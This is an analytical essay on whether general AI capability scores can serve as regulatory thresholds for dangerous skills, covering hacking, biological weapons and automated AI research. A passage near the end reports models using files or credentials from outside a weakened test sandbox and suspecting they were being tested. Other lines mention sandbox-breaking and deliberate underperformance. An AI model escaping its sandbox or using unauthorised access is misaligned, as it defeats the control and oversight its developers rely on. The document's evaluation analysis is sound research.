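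OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* accordingly claims that the model "saturates" the test, while the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The standard harness is fairer for ranking Astra against a competitor, but the higher score is more relevant to judging what Astra could do on its own or in the hands of a criminal, since nobody outside a test would wipe its memory after each step. Whether Astra crossed an 80% threshold would depend on a few features of the surrounding software. Anyone who writes such a rule therefore has to specify the harness too, and should probably choose the one that gets the best performance out of the model.

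The result weakens one argument for calm, Ruthenis's 2023 view that language models only filled in templates from their training. A model that learns a strange game as quickly as a person is harder to describe that way, although he could answer that a model with enough practice has a template for strange games. OpenAI and its rivals can write any number of similar games and train on them, and a high score might then show only skill at this type of puzzle. The foundation says the result does not prove AGI, because its environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

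ARC-AGI-3 is now poorly suited to setting a threshold for future models. Astra scores close to the maximum with the better harness, so the test can't distinguish a model that learns games as well as a person from one that learns everything better than a person. Its games are also harmless by design, and the test can't show at what score a model could learn to build a weapon.

### AGI as a percentage

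OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people might later see it as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that operate largely on their own and do better than people at most economically valuable work. To apply that definition, someone would have to decide which work counts and wait to see how AI performs in the economy.

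*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a way to measure AGI, which it defines as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities fit together. Ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, each contribute up to 10 percentage points, so a model that reaches the adult standard in all ten scores 100%.

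GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 did very well in mathematics, reading and writing, but scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from one session to the next. Both models are now well behind the leading models, so these scores are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of current AI.

The total does not show which abilities a model is weak in, and that matters most for danger. A model with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory would score 90%, but by the next day it would forget everything it had learned about its task. A model that fell slightly short in every ability could also score 90%, and only this one could build up knowledge of an unfamiliar domain over several weeks. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to any single score applies here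 too. A regulator could avoid relying on a single score by setting a separate minimum for each ability, and might reasonably care more about on-the-spot reasoning and memory than about hearing.

The scale stops at the level of an educated adult, so it doesn't measure superhuman ability. A system that was far better than any human hacker but ordinary in other respects would get no extra points for its superhuman hacking. This limit makes sense for a definition of AGI, which is meant to establish whether a machine has the full human range, but it makes the percentage a poor warning of a system that becomes dangerous by greatly exceeding people at a few things.

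### What a question demands

ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels"), a method published in *Nature* in 2026, starts from the tasks instead of the models. It rates how much each question requires of 18 abilities chosen in advance, including reasoning, attention, metacognition and knowledge of various sciences. Each ability has a written rating guide. A chemistry problem might demand a lot of scientific knowledge and moderate reasoning but no understanding of other minds.

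Once thousands of questions have ratings, the researchers plot how often a model succeeds at each level of demand. Success falls as demand rises, and the level at which it falls shows how much of the ability the model has. The result is a profile of 18 numbers.

The researchers can then compare a model's profile with the demands of a question it has never attempted and predict whether it will succeed. They tested this on 15 models and measured accuracy by how often the method gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. On kinds of task that were new to the method, it scored between 73% and 85%, depending on the model.

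The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to check whether 14 well-known tests measure the abilities their designers claim. The best match was 40%, for a test of university-level science. Nine tests scored zero, including a set of questions labelled simply "reasoning". A model can therefore do well on a reasoning test because it knows a lot or because it can handle long questions.

ADeLe has an advantage over the ECI as the basis for a threshold because written guides fix its levels. An ECI score depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data, and these change every few months. Level 4 on ADeLe's reasoning scale should mean the same thing in ten years. The team also argues that a profile of scores predicts more than a single number does. One of ADeLe's scales measures how long a task would take a person, much like METR's horizon. This scale was very informative but worked better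 combined with the others.

A regulator could use the scales to assess a model's potential for harm without asking it to do anything dangerous. Specialists could rate how much each step of a plausible attack demands of the 18 abilities, then check which models' profiles meet those demands. Nobody has shown that this would work. ADeLe's predictions concern exam-style questions with correct answers, whereas an attack involves a long sequence of steps in an environment that responds to them.

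The team is comparing its own method with competing ones, and its evidence is old. The strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1 from 2024, which scores about 24 points below GPT-6 Astra on the ECI. The team acknowledges that AI has advanced a lot since then and is asking other researchers to help with a new version. Its conclusion that AI "can reason, but only up to a point" is probably still true, though that point will have moved.

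Other organisations have also proposed profiles. Google DeepMind published one in March 2026, and the OECD has a set of scales on which experts assign levels to AI systems. The OECD's version is simpler for policymakers, but it relies on the experts' judgement instead of test results.

### Training compute and the European rule

The European Union applies its legal threshold of 10²⁵ training operations without testing the model. For an ordinary language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) the model reads during training. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold.

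The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Such a model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that any model above the compute threshold has these capabilities.

The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Crossing the threshold doesn't stop development. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold.

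No other law treats generality so clearly as the trigger. A protein-design model would be exempt from these duties, however much computing power its developers used, because it isn't general-purpose. The Act's criteria for which developers to examine thus reflect the view that broad capability brings danger, though the duties themselves require developers to look for particular risks.

The legal definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones, so it identifies the current leaders rather than a fixed level of danger. A model that matched the best in 2024 no longer does, though it can do just as much harm as before. The figure of 10²⁵ operations, by contrast, stays fixed until the Commission changes it, even as developers learn to get more capability from each operation.

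DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, shows how quickly that happens. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 133, compared with 129 for the large Llama model released five months earlier. The margins of error overlap, so the two may be equally capable, but DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the computation. Training compute also doesn't reflect how long a model reasons when someone uses it, or the harness around it.

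In return, regulators can have a number before anyone has run a test. A developer plans its computing budget months in advance, and although it might misreport the figure, it can't lower it by training the model to underperform. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues preferred to use this number to decide which models deserve a closer look. For that purpose, a rough number available early may be more useful than an accurate one available only after training.

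### The six measures compared

The last column of the table is the weakest because none of the six measures includes a level at which a particular harm becomes possible. Anyone who sets a threshold on one of them has to get that level from another source.

| Measure | Does it reach unfamiliar domains? | Is it unsaturated? | Is it hard to game? | Does a high value indicate a harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
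| ECI | Barely; most of its benchmarks cover familiar subjects | Yes, while researchers keep adding harder benchmarks | Partly; training for one benchmark has a limited effect | No |
| Time horizon | No; it covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity | No; unreliable above 16 hours | Partly; developers can train on similar tasks | Indirectly; long unsupervised work matters for loss of control |
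| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, but only in closed games | Barely; 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | Partly; developers can write practice games | No |
| AGI definition | Partly; on-the-spot reasoning is one ability in ten | Yes for GPT-5, but it stops at the level of an educated adult | Partly; it covers many abilities, but developers can train for the tests | No |
| ADeLe | Partly; it predicts results on new kinds of question | Uncertain; its published results stop at o1 | Partly; its ratings show what a test really measures | Not yet; specialists could rate the steps of an attack |
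| Training compute | No; it measures what went into a model | Yes; it has no maximum | Hard to fake, but efficient training gets round it | Only because the law presumes it |

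## Whether dangerous skills follow general capability

A general capability score can serve as a warning only if dangerous skills rise with it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an apparently clear example of this. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected partners. Anthropic's researchers said they had not explicitly trained the model to hack.

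### Two months between models

To break into a program, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. In March 2026 Anthropic described Opus 4.6, which it had released the month before, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Both models tried to exploit flaws in Firefox that Mozilla has since repaired. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partway another 29 times.

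In another test, the researchers ran models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each got beyond tier 2 only once, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets. Opus 4.6 scores about three points higher than Sonnet 4.6 on the ECI, but this modest lead in general capability made no visible difference to the most serious results.

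Users didn't need to be security experts to get a complete exploit from Mythos Preview. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for one in the evening and had it by morning.

These are a developer's tests of its own model, but AISI, the British testing body, also found a large improvement. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

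The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. A newer version of the model, under the same name, later finished it in three of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

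### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Carlini and colleagues attribute the new skills to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and attacking software. These results from a real product fit the blue-cars argument well, since Anthropic wanted a model that was good at programming and got one that was also good at hacking.

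Anthropic's claim is weaker evidence about general reasoning. Developers train their models heavily on code, and exploits are code. A model that has learned to trace how a program behaves, spot mistakes and test its own fixes already has most of the skills a hacker needs. Programming is much closer to writing exploits than it is to virology. Anthropic's wording also doesn't rule out that the training data contained a lot of security work, and outsiders can't inspect the data to check.

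Epoch AI's work on "Claudiness" gives another reason for caution. Claude models already stood out at agentic tasks, and hacking a network is an agentic task. If Anthropic developed that strength further, its models' hacking would have improved faster than their overall capability, and a general factor would explain only part of the improvement.

A cleaner experiment would be to train two models the same way, except that one sees very little code. If both became good hackers when given a programming manual, general reasoning would be the likely cause. If only the code-trained model did, the cause would be programming skill that transfers to hacking, and a developer could slow the growth of that ability by training less on code. Few companies would want to, since programming is among the most valuable things their models do.

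### Seven months ahead of trend

The ordinary ECI includes almost no hacking tests, so it can't measure how far hacking ability jumped. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate index that can. Epoch AI adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to its general collection and estimates how hard every test is. It then holds those difficulties fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from the model's cybersecurity results alone. A model that scores higher on this index than on the general one is better at hacking than its other results would suggest.

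Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that the version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released two weeks later, was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because the intervals overlap, the gap between the two models is less certain than their lead over the trend. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, which explains some of the public disagreement about whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's cyber capabilities.

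AISI saw the same acceleration in the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend. Two companies produced these models within weeks of each other, so an accident in one company's training data is unlikely to explain the acceleration, though a shared focus on coding agents plausibly could.

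General capability, by contrast, rose at close to its usual rate. According to Epoch AI, the best general score rose 12.5 points, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. At the usual 14 points a year, it would have risen by just under 12.

Epoch AI has not published a general score for Mythos Preview, but a rough estimate is possible from its successor, Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking and presumably at least as capable overall. Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, scored 162.5, so Mythos Preview's score was probably no higher than that. That would have put it at most about three months ahead of the general trend, give or take three months for measurement error. Seven months of progress adds about 8 points on the general scale, so a seven-month lead in April would have meant a score of about 167,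 which no model reached until GPT-6 Astra in September.

### Whose trend?

The jump looked larger when Mythos Preview was compared only with earlier Claude models. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, probably with more internal benchmarks. The writer Benjamin Todd interprets that index as showing about six months of progress in just over two months. Rathod (2026) estimates that recent progress on the index was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one places the change. The range is wide partly because most of the benchmarks had become too easy to measure the model precisely.

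The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale to include other companies. Zvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Naam found Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead, without an acceleration across the industry. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the conversion means much. But if Naam is right, the same model could surprise its developer and seem unremarkable to a regulator who watched only the industry's best general score.

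Not everyone accepts that the hacking jump was large. *How good is Mythos?* argues that some of the published charts show a lead of roughly two months and are compatible with no lead. Epoch AI's interval barely excludes a lead that small. Much of Epoch AI's estimate comes from newer and harder tests of exploit writing. On several older tests, the best models were already near the maximum score, so even a large difference in ability would have changed the scores only slightly.

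### How a skill can follow general capability and still jump

Across a wider group of models, general capability still predicts hacking ability fairly well. Epoch AI collected results on CyScenarioBench, whose tasks require a model to carry out a hacking operation from start to finish.

| Model | General ECI | CyScenarioBench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 152.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 0% |
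| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 16.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 162.5, measured as Fable 5 | 36.7% |

Four models are a very small sample, but none of them is better than another at one ability and worse at the other. This is compatible with a jump of seven months, because individual models can deviate from the trend even when the correlation is high.

Suppose the models in a sample have general scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each model's hacking score equals its general score plus a deviation of its own, and these deviations have a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between the two scores is then

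10/√(10² + 5²) ≈ 0.89

This correlation is about as high as such correlations get in practice. The median correlation between the ECI and the individual benchmarks that Epoch AI examined is 0.90, and it is that high partly because the ECI includes those benchmarks. Yet a lead of seven months, or about 8 points, is 1.6 standard deviations in this example. If the deviations follow a bell curve, about one model in 20 will be at least that far ahead in hacking. Companies release dozens of models a year, so we should expect at least one of them to have such a lead.

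Mixing old models with new ones raises the correlation, but regulators mostly have to compare models released within a few months of each other. If those models' general scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points and the deviations stay at 5, the correlation falls to 0.51, and the general score is a much weaker guide to which model is dangerous.

Success rates in hacking can also jump because an attack fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step 70% of the time will complete a ten-step attack about 3% of the time. If it improves to 90% on each step, it will complete the attack about 35% of the time. Similarly, in AISI's company network test, the average number of completed steps rose by 38% between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, while completed attacks rose from none to three in ten attempts.

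This multiplication probably explains some of the difference between two exploits and 181. It is less likely to explain the whole seven months, because Epoch AI already assumes in its index that scores rise steeply once a model's ability approaches a test's difficulty.

### Finding flaws was already easy

The evidence for a jump in ability is much weaker for finding software flaws than for exploiting them. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program, but many small models searching in parallel could cover a lot of code.

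The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had reportedly checked their code with several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so perhaps there was little left to find.

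Disclosures of serious flaws rose sharply after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 large organisations disclosed around 1,500 in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before then. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model for defensive work. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

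Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance at exploiting flaws, while its advantage in finding them probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered. This conclusion could change, because nobody has a good test of finding flaws in source code on which the best models don't already score near the maximum. For now, hacking looks like at least two skills, with the ability to find flaws improving fairly steadily and the ability to exploit them improving suddenly.

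Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Models may remember some of these flaws from training, so the test doesn't measure skill alone. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that the two models were roughly level on Anthropic's other hacking tests, though Mythos 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 on nearly every test the company ran. Unless those hacking tests had become too easy, Mythos 5.2's general lead brought little extra ability to attack.

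### A general score as an alarm for hacking

In April 2026, a regulator with only the general index would probably have known that Mythos Preview deserved attention, because it scored at or near the top. But thirteen models set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, so an alarm for every record would have gone off about every seven weeks. The regulator could not have told from the score that Mythos Preview could write exploits overnight and that its predecessors mostly couldn't.

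A threshold fixed in advance would have done worse. Someone who saw in February that Opus 4.6 almost never wrote a working exploit, and projected the general trend forward, would have expected Mythos Preview's level of exploit writing several months later than it came. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, that forecast was probably off by at least four months, and only two months separated the two models.

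Anthropic's own index would have given a better warning inside the company. It showed an unusually large increase from one Claude model to the next, which would have been a good reason to run more tests. But it was direct tests of hacking that showed Anthropic what kind of danger it had created. Even on those tests, scores were already close to the maximum, so its researchers turned to searching real software for unknown flaws.

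Dangerous hacking skill follows general capability over a year or two, so general scores are a sensible way to decide which models to test. But those scores would not have shown how dangerous Mythos Preview was, or that the danger lay in hacking.

### Novices in the laboratory

Evidence about biological weapons is harder to interpret because nobody can safely measure the harm itself. The closest thing to a direct test is a randomised trial in which 153 novices did hands-on laboratory work, some of them with AI models from mid-2025. On the trial's main measure, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

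Those percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other, which is too few to establish much. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial might have missed a near doubling of the novices' success rate. The result does count against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists, because a trial of this size would have detected an effect that large.

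The result is also a reason for caution about using general scores to predict practical laboratory skill. The best models of mid-2025 scored between about 147 and 150 on the ECI, roughly 20 points above the original GPT-4, and could answer difficult science questions, but they produced no measurable benefit in the laboratory. Much of laboratory work depends on handling equipment, noticing that a sample looks wrong and repeating a procedure until it works, and text benchmarks measure very little of that.

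No comparable trial has tested models from 2026. GPT-6 Astra scores 17 points higher than GPT-5 on the ECI, a gap almost as large as the one between the original GPT-4 and the best models of mid-2025. Anyone who cites the trial as reassurance about current models is assuming that those 17 points made no difference to a beginner in a laboratory, which might be true but can't be determined from the trial.

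### CB-1 and CB-2

For the newest models, the main public evidence is what developers conclude in their system cards. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

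Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, and placed Opus 5 at CB-1. Mythos 5.2 also stayed below CB-2.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi quotes some of the results behind the latest decision. Teams worked on research problems with help from Mythos 5.2, including one problem involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

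One number nearly doubled within two months, while the number that seems most closely tied to real danger stayed low. Zvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed it. He also doubts that this method will detect when a model does become dangerous.

MCNAIR's outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1 points out how much Anthropic relies on tests with human participants. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Tests with people are slow and expensive, which is one reason a general score would be convenient if it could replace them.

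A comparison of two Anthropic models suggests that a general capability score couldn't identify the point at which AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. Opus 5 scores 161.6 on the ECI and Fable 5 scores 162.5, a difference well within the margin of error. But when Fable 5.1 blocks a biology request, Anthropic has Opus 5 answer it. IntuitionLabs quotes Anthropic as explaining that Opus 5 "does not have the same level of biological capability as Fable 5". Both models have CB-1 capabilities, so they differ in degree, but Anthropic considers the difference large enough to base a safeguard on.

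When Fable 5.2 blocks a hacking request, the request goes to the older Opus 4.8, while blocked biology requests still go to Opus 5. Anthropic presumably considers Opus 5 safe enough for the biology questions but not for the hacking ones. If it judged both risks by one general score, it would have no reason to send the requests to different models.

Other developers assess marginal risk instead. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the Beam model adds an "immaterial" amount to what people can already do with open-weight models. That could be true even if every model in the comparison were dangerous. The report also cautions that higher accuracy on its multiple-choice chemistry questions doesn't by itself demonstrate an ability to make weapons.

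### Hazard tests and general scores

Researchers can also test the connection by measuring how closely scores on hazard benchmarks correlate with general capability scores. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper, made this approach well known by showing that many supposed safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. The models it covered are now far behind the leading ones. Newer studies suggest that the strength of the correlation depends on the questions in the benchmark.

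Many questions in hazard benchmarks test ordinary science. *FUSE* (2026) describes a bank of 3,773 chemistry and biology questions, of which 3,469 test the scientific background a weapon-maker would need and only 304 are specific to hazards. About 92% of the total score therefore comes from material a good science student might know, so the score is likely to rise with general capability.

Models do worse on a narrower set of 138 questions in the same bank. Accuracy was up to 16.8 percentage points lower than on the full bank for Claude 3 Haiku, an old and weak model, and 14.8 points lower for Kimi K3, a strong one from July 2026. The gap barely shrank even though the two models are about 40 points apart on the ECI, a huge difference in general capability. *FUSE* infers that general scientific proficiency overstates operational hazard knowledge, which would mean that using a general science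 score as a proxy for dangerous knowledge caused too much alarm about both models.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested 32 language models on generating biological sequences and measured how often the results appeared to be functionally hazardous. This rate correlated at 0.82 with how often a model could produce a valid sequence at all, and the correlation was just as strong after the researchers adjusted for how often each model refused. The dangerous skill thus followed a more basic skill in the same field. People could easily mistake this for evidence that it follows general capability, which the 0.82 correlation does not measure.

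One of the study's two highest hazard rates for any single category came from an open-weight model that scores 141 on the ECI, 26 points below GPT-6 Astra and lower than many models that nobody considers a biological threat. The study assessed the sequences by computer, so nobody knows whether they would work. Even so, a threshold of 160 would have missed this model, as would a rule based only on refusal rates, which had almost no correlation with hazard across the whole group of models.

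Small samples are a serious problem in this kind of research. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited benchmarks of how safely AI agents behave. Across the first nine models, one safety measure correlated at 0.85 with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, which would have suggested that safer behaviour was little more than general knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16.

That audit concerns what models choose to do, not what they are able to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) similarly found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality, as judged by users, and their safety when they had the opportunity to use dangerous capabilities. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This behaviour became much rarer as the models became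 more capable, although Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often that it was being tested. A general score could at most show that a model is able to escape, and it would not help predict whether the model will try.

### What a general score would have missed in biology

Opus 5 and the model underlying both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 each have an ECI score and a published CB finding, but two models give a regulator very little data for calibrating a threshold. Both score above 160, and Anthropic judged that both had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. A regulator using a threshold of 160 would have selected both for biological testing. The regulator could not have inferred from the scores whether the models would help a beginner succeed in a laboratory, because the only randomised evidence comes from weaker models and is too imprecise to extrapolate.

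A threshold based on general capability would also have missed dangers from specialised models. The protein and genome tools that RAND rated Red have no ECI score, and the study of biological sequences suggests that even some language models with middling scores can do worrying things in a narrow part of biology. At the top of the range, Opus 5 and Fable 5 are nearly equal in general capability, yet their developer blocks one from answering some questions that it lets the other answer.

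General capability is therefore a less reliable warning sign for biology than for hacking. With hacking, the general trend led to the right conclusion several months late, and direct tests could correct it quickly because an exploit either works or doesn't. In biology, nobody has yet established what the general score should be compared with. Developers can use the score to decide which chatbots to examine first, but they need biological tests to learn what those chatbots can do in biology. Regulators who also want to cover specialised tools have to find them by some other means.

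## How much warning a threshold would give

A warning is useful only if it gives people time to act before the danger arrives. Someone who relied on the general trend would have expected Mythos Preview's hacking skill several months later than it came. Future warnings could be even less timely if abilities arrive abruptly or if AI begins to speed up its own development. Even a slow change gives no warning if testers fail to notice it.

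### Steady averages and sudden scores

The best score on the ECI has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Scores on individual tests have risen much less steadily. In CORE-Bench, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six months.

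Zvi explains that scores on a fixed test usually follow an S-shaped curve because the gap in difficulty between the easiest and hardest questions is smaller than the designers think. If the best models gain 14 points a year on the ECI, and that gain raises the best score on a test from 10% to 90%, then by the ECI's formula the best scores in four successive years would be about 0.1%, 10%, 90% and 99.9%. If the questions covered a wider range of difficulty and the curve were a third as steep, the scores from the second year on would be 10%, 32%, 68% and 90%, reaching 90% two years later than on the first test.

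The wider test gives much better warning. On the steep test, a model with a true success rate of 0.1% would usually get all 100 questions wrong, so testers couldn't distinguish it from a model with no ability. Zvi thinks designers could build tests with a much wider range but rarely have, because everyone underestimated how fast AI would improve.

A jump on one test is therefore weak evidence that the underlying ability jumped. But success at some harmful tasks, such as multi-step attacks, can also jump even if the underlying ability doesn't. Forecasters can use the general trend to estimate when models will begin to succeed at these tasks, but only if they know the level of ability at which success starts to rise. They usually learn this from the first partial successes.

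### When each gain helps produce the next

Ability itself could also accelerate. One of Ruthenis's commenters proposed a geometric series that shows how this might happen without any sudden change in the cause. Each gain helps researchers make another gain *r* times as large, so an initial gain of *a* grows to a total of *a*/(1 − *r*).

| *r* | Total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2*a* |
| 0.8 | 5*a* |
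| 0.9 | 10*a* |
| 0.99 | 100*a* |

If *r* rises steadily by 0.1 a year, the total takes three years to go from 2*a* to 5*a*, another year to reach 10*a*, and then less than eleven months to reach 100*a*.

In principle, an observer could see this coming. Dividing *a* by the total gives 1 − *r*, which in this example falls in a straight line towards zero, from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in successive years. But this calculation requires a scale on which a gain twice as large gets a number twice as large, and nobody has such a scale for AI capability. *r* might also stop rising. If it settled at 0.8, the total would stay at 5*a* and there would be no runaway.

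### AI research as a threshold

The most obvious way for such a feedback loop to form is through AI systems that do AI research, so Anthropic has a threshold for this capability. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, which Anthropic describes as roughly "compressing two years of AI R&D progress into one". Anthropic intends the threshold to catch a feedback loop early, before progress becomes extremely fast.

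The second condition doesn't mention general reasoning, so a model that was brilliant at improving training code but mediocre at everything else could meet it. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because so much talent and computing power already go into improving models that a narrow contribution would have to be extreme to double the pace.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of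 work* puts the starting figure at 1% in March. Either way, the rise took about half a year. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and none of it had reached AL5.

Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and notes that its own models made the ratings. Outsiders can't easily check how the models distinguished collaborating from leading, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact percentage.

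AI can lead a quarter of the work without coming close to doubling the pace of progress. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, a 100-day project would take 74 days, which is 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to eliminate half the work. The example is crude, since Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, and researchers can use the time they save to try more ideas. But it shows why the share of work that AI leads could rise a long way before overall progress changed much.

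The share could also rise quickly. If it followed an S-shaped curve through 1% in February and 26% in August, it would pass 50% about two months later and 90% in early 2027. Two points are a very weak basis for a forecast, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first. Even so, a company that planned to act at 50% should not assume it had years to prepare.

### Did Mythos Preview cross the line?

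When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, it tested for acceleration using its own version of the ECI. It fitted one straight line to the scores of older record-setting Claude models and another to those of newer ones, then divided the second slope by the first. For example, slopes of 10 and 25 points a year would give a ratio of 2.5.

The range of 1.86 to 4.3 that Rathod reported came from trying three possible places for the bend. The choice of benchmarks also affected the result. Still, progress had apparently sped up, possibly by much more than a factor of two.

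Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because the threshold covers only acceleration caused by AI. The company interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and found that they had little help from the AI models of the time. The interviews are its most direct evidence but also the hardest to check, because it disclosed the details of the advances only to some outside reviewers.

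Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company doesn't think this makes progress four times as fast, because researchers need computing power to test promising ideas at scale and extra research effort brings diminishing returns. It estimated that productivity would have to rise about ten times further to double progress. Some staff had also credited the model with major research contributions in its first weeks of internal use. The company investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or that the model had carried out a plan a person had specified.

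Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the old trend, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview had been 5.8 points above it. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead. This fits one large step better than a lasting change of pace, but Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it is weak evidence about the best Anthropic could do. In July the company reached the same conclusion about Opus 5, which it said was "not close to substituting" for its researchers.

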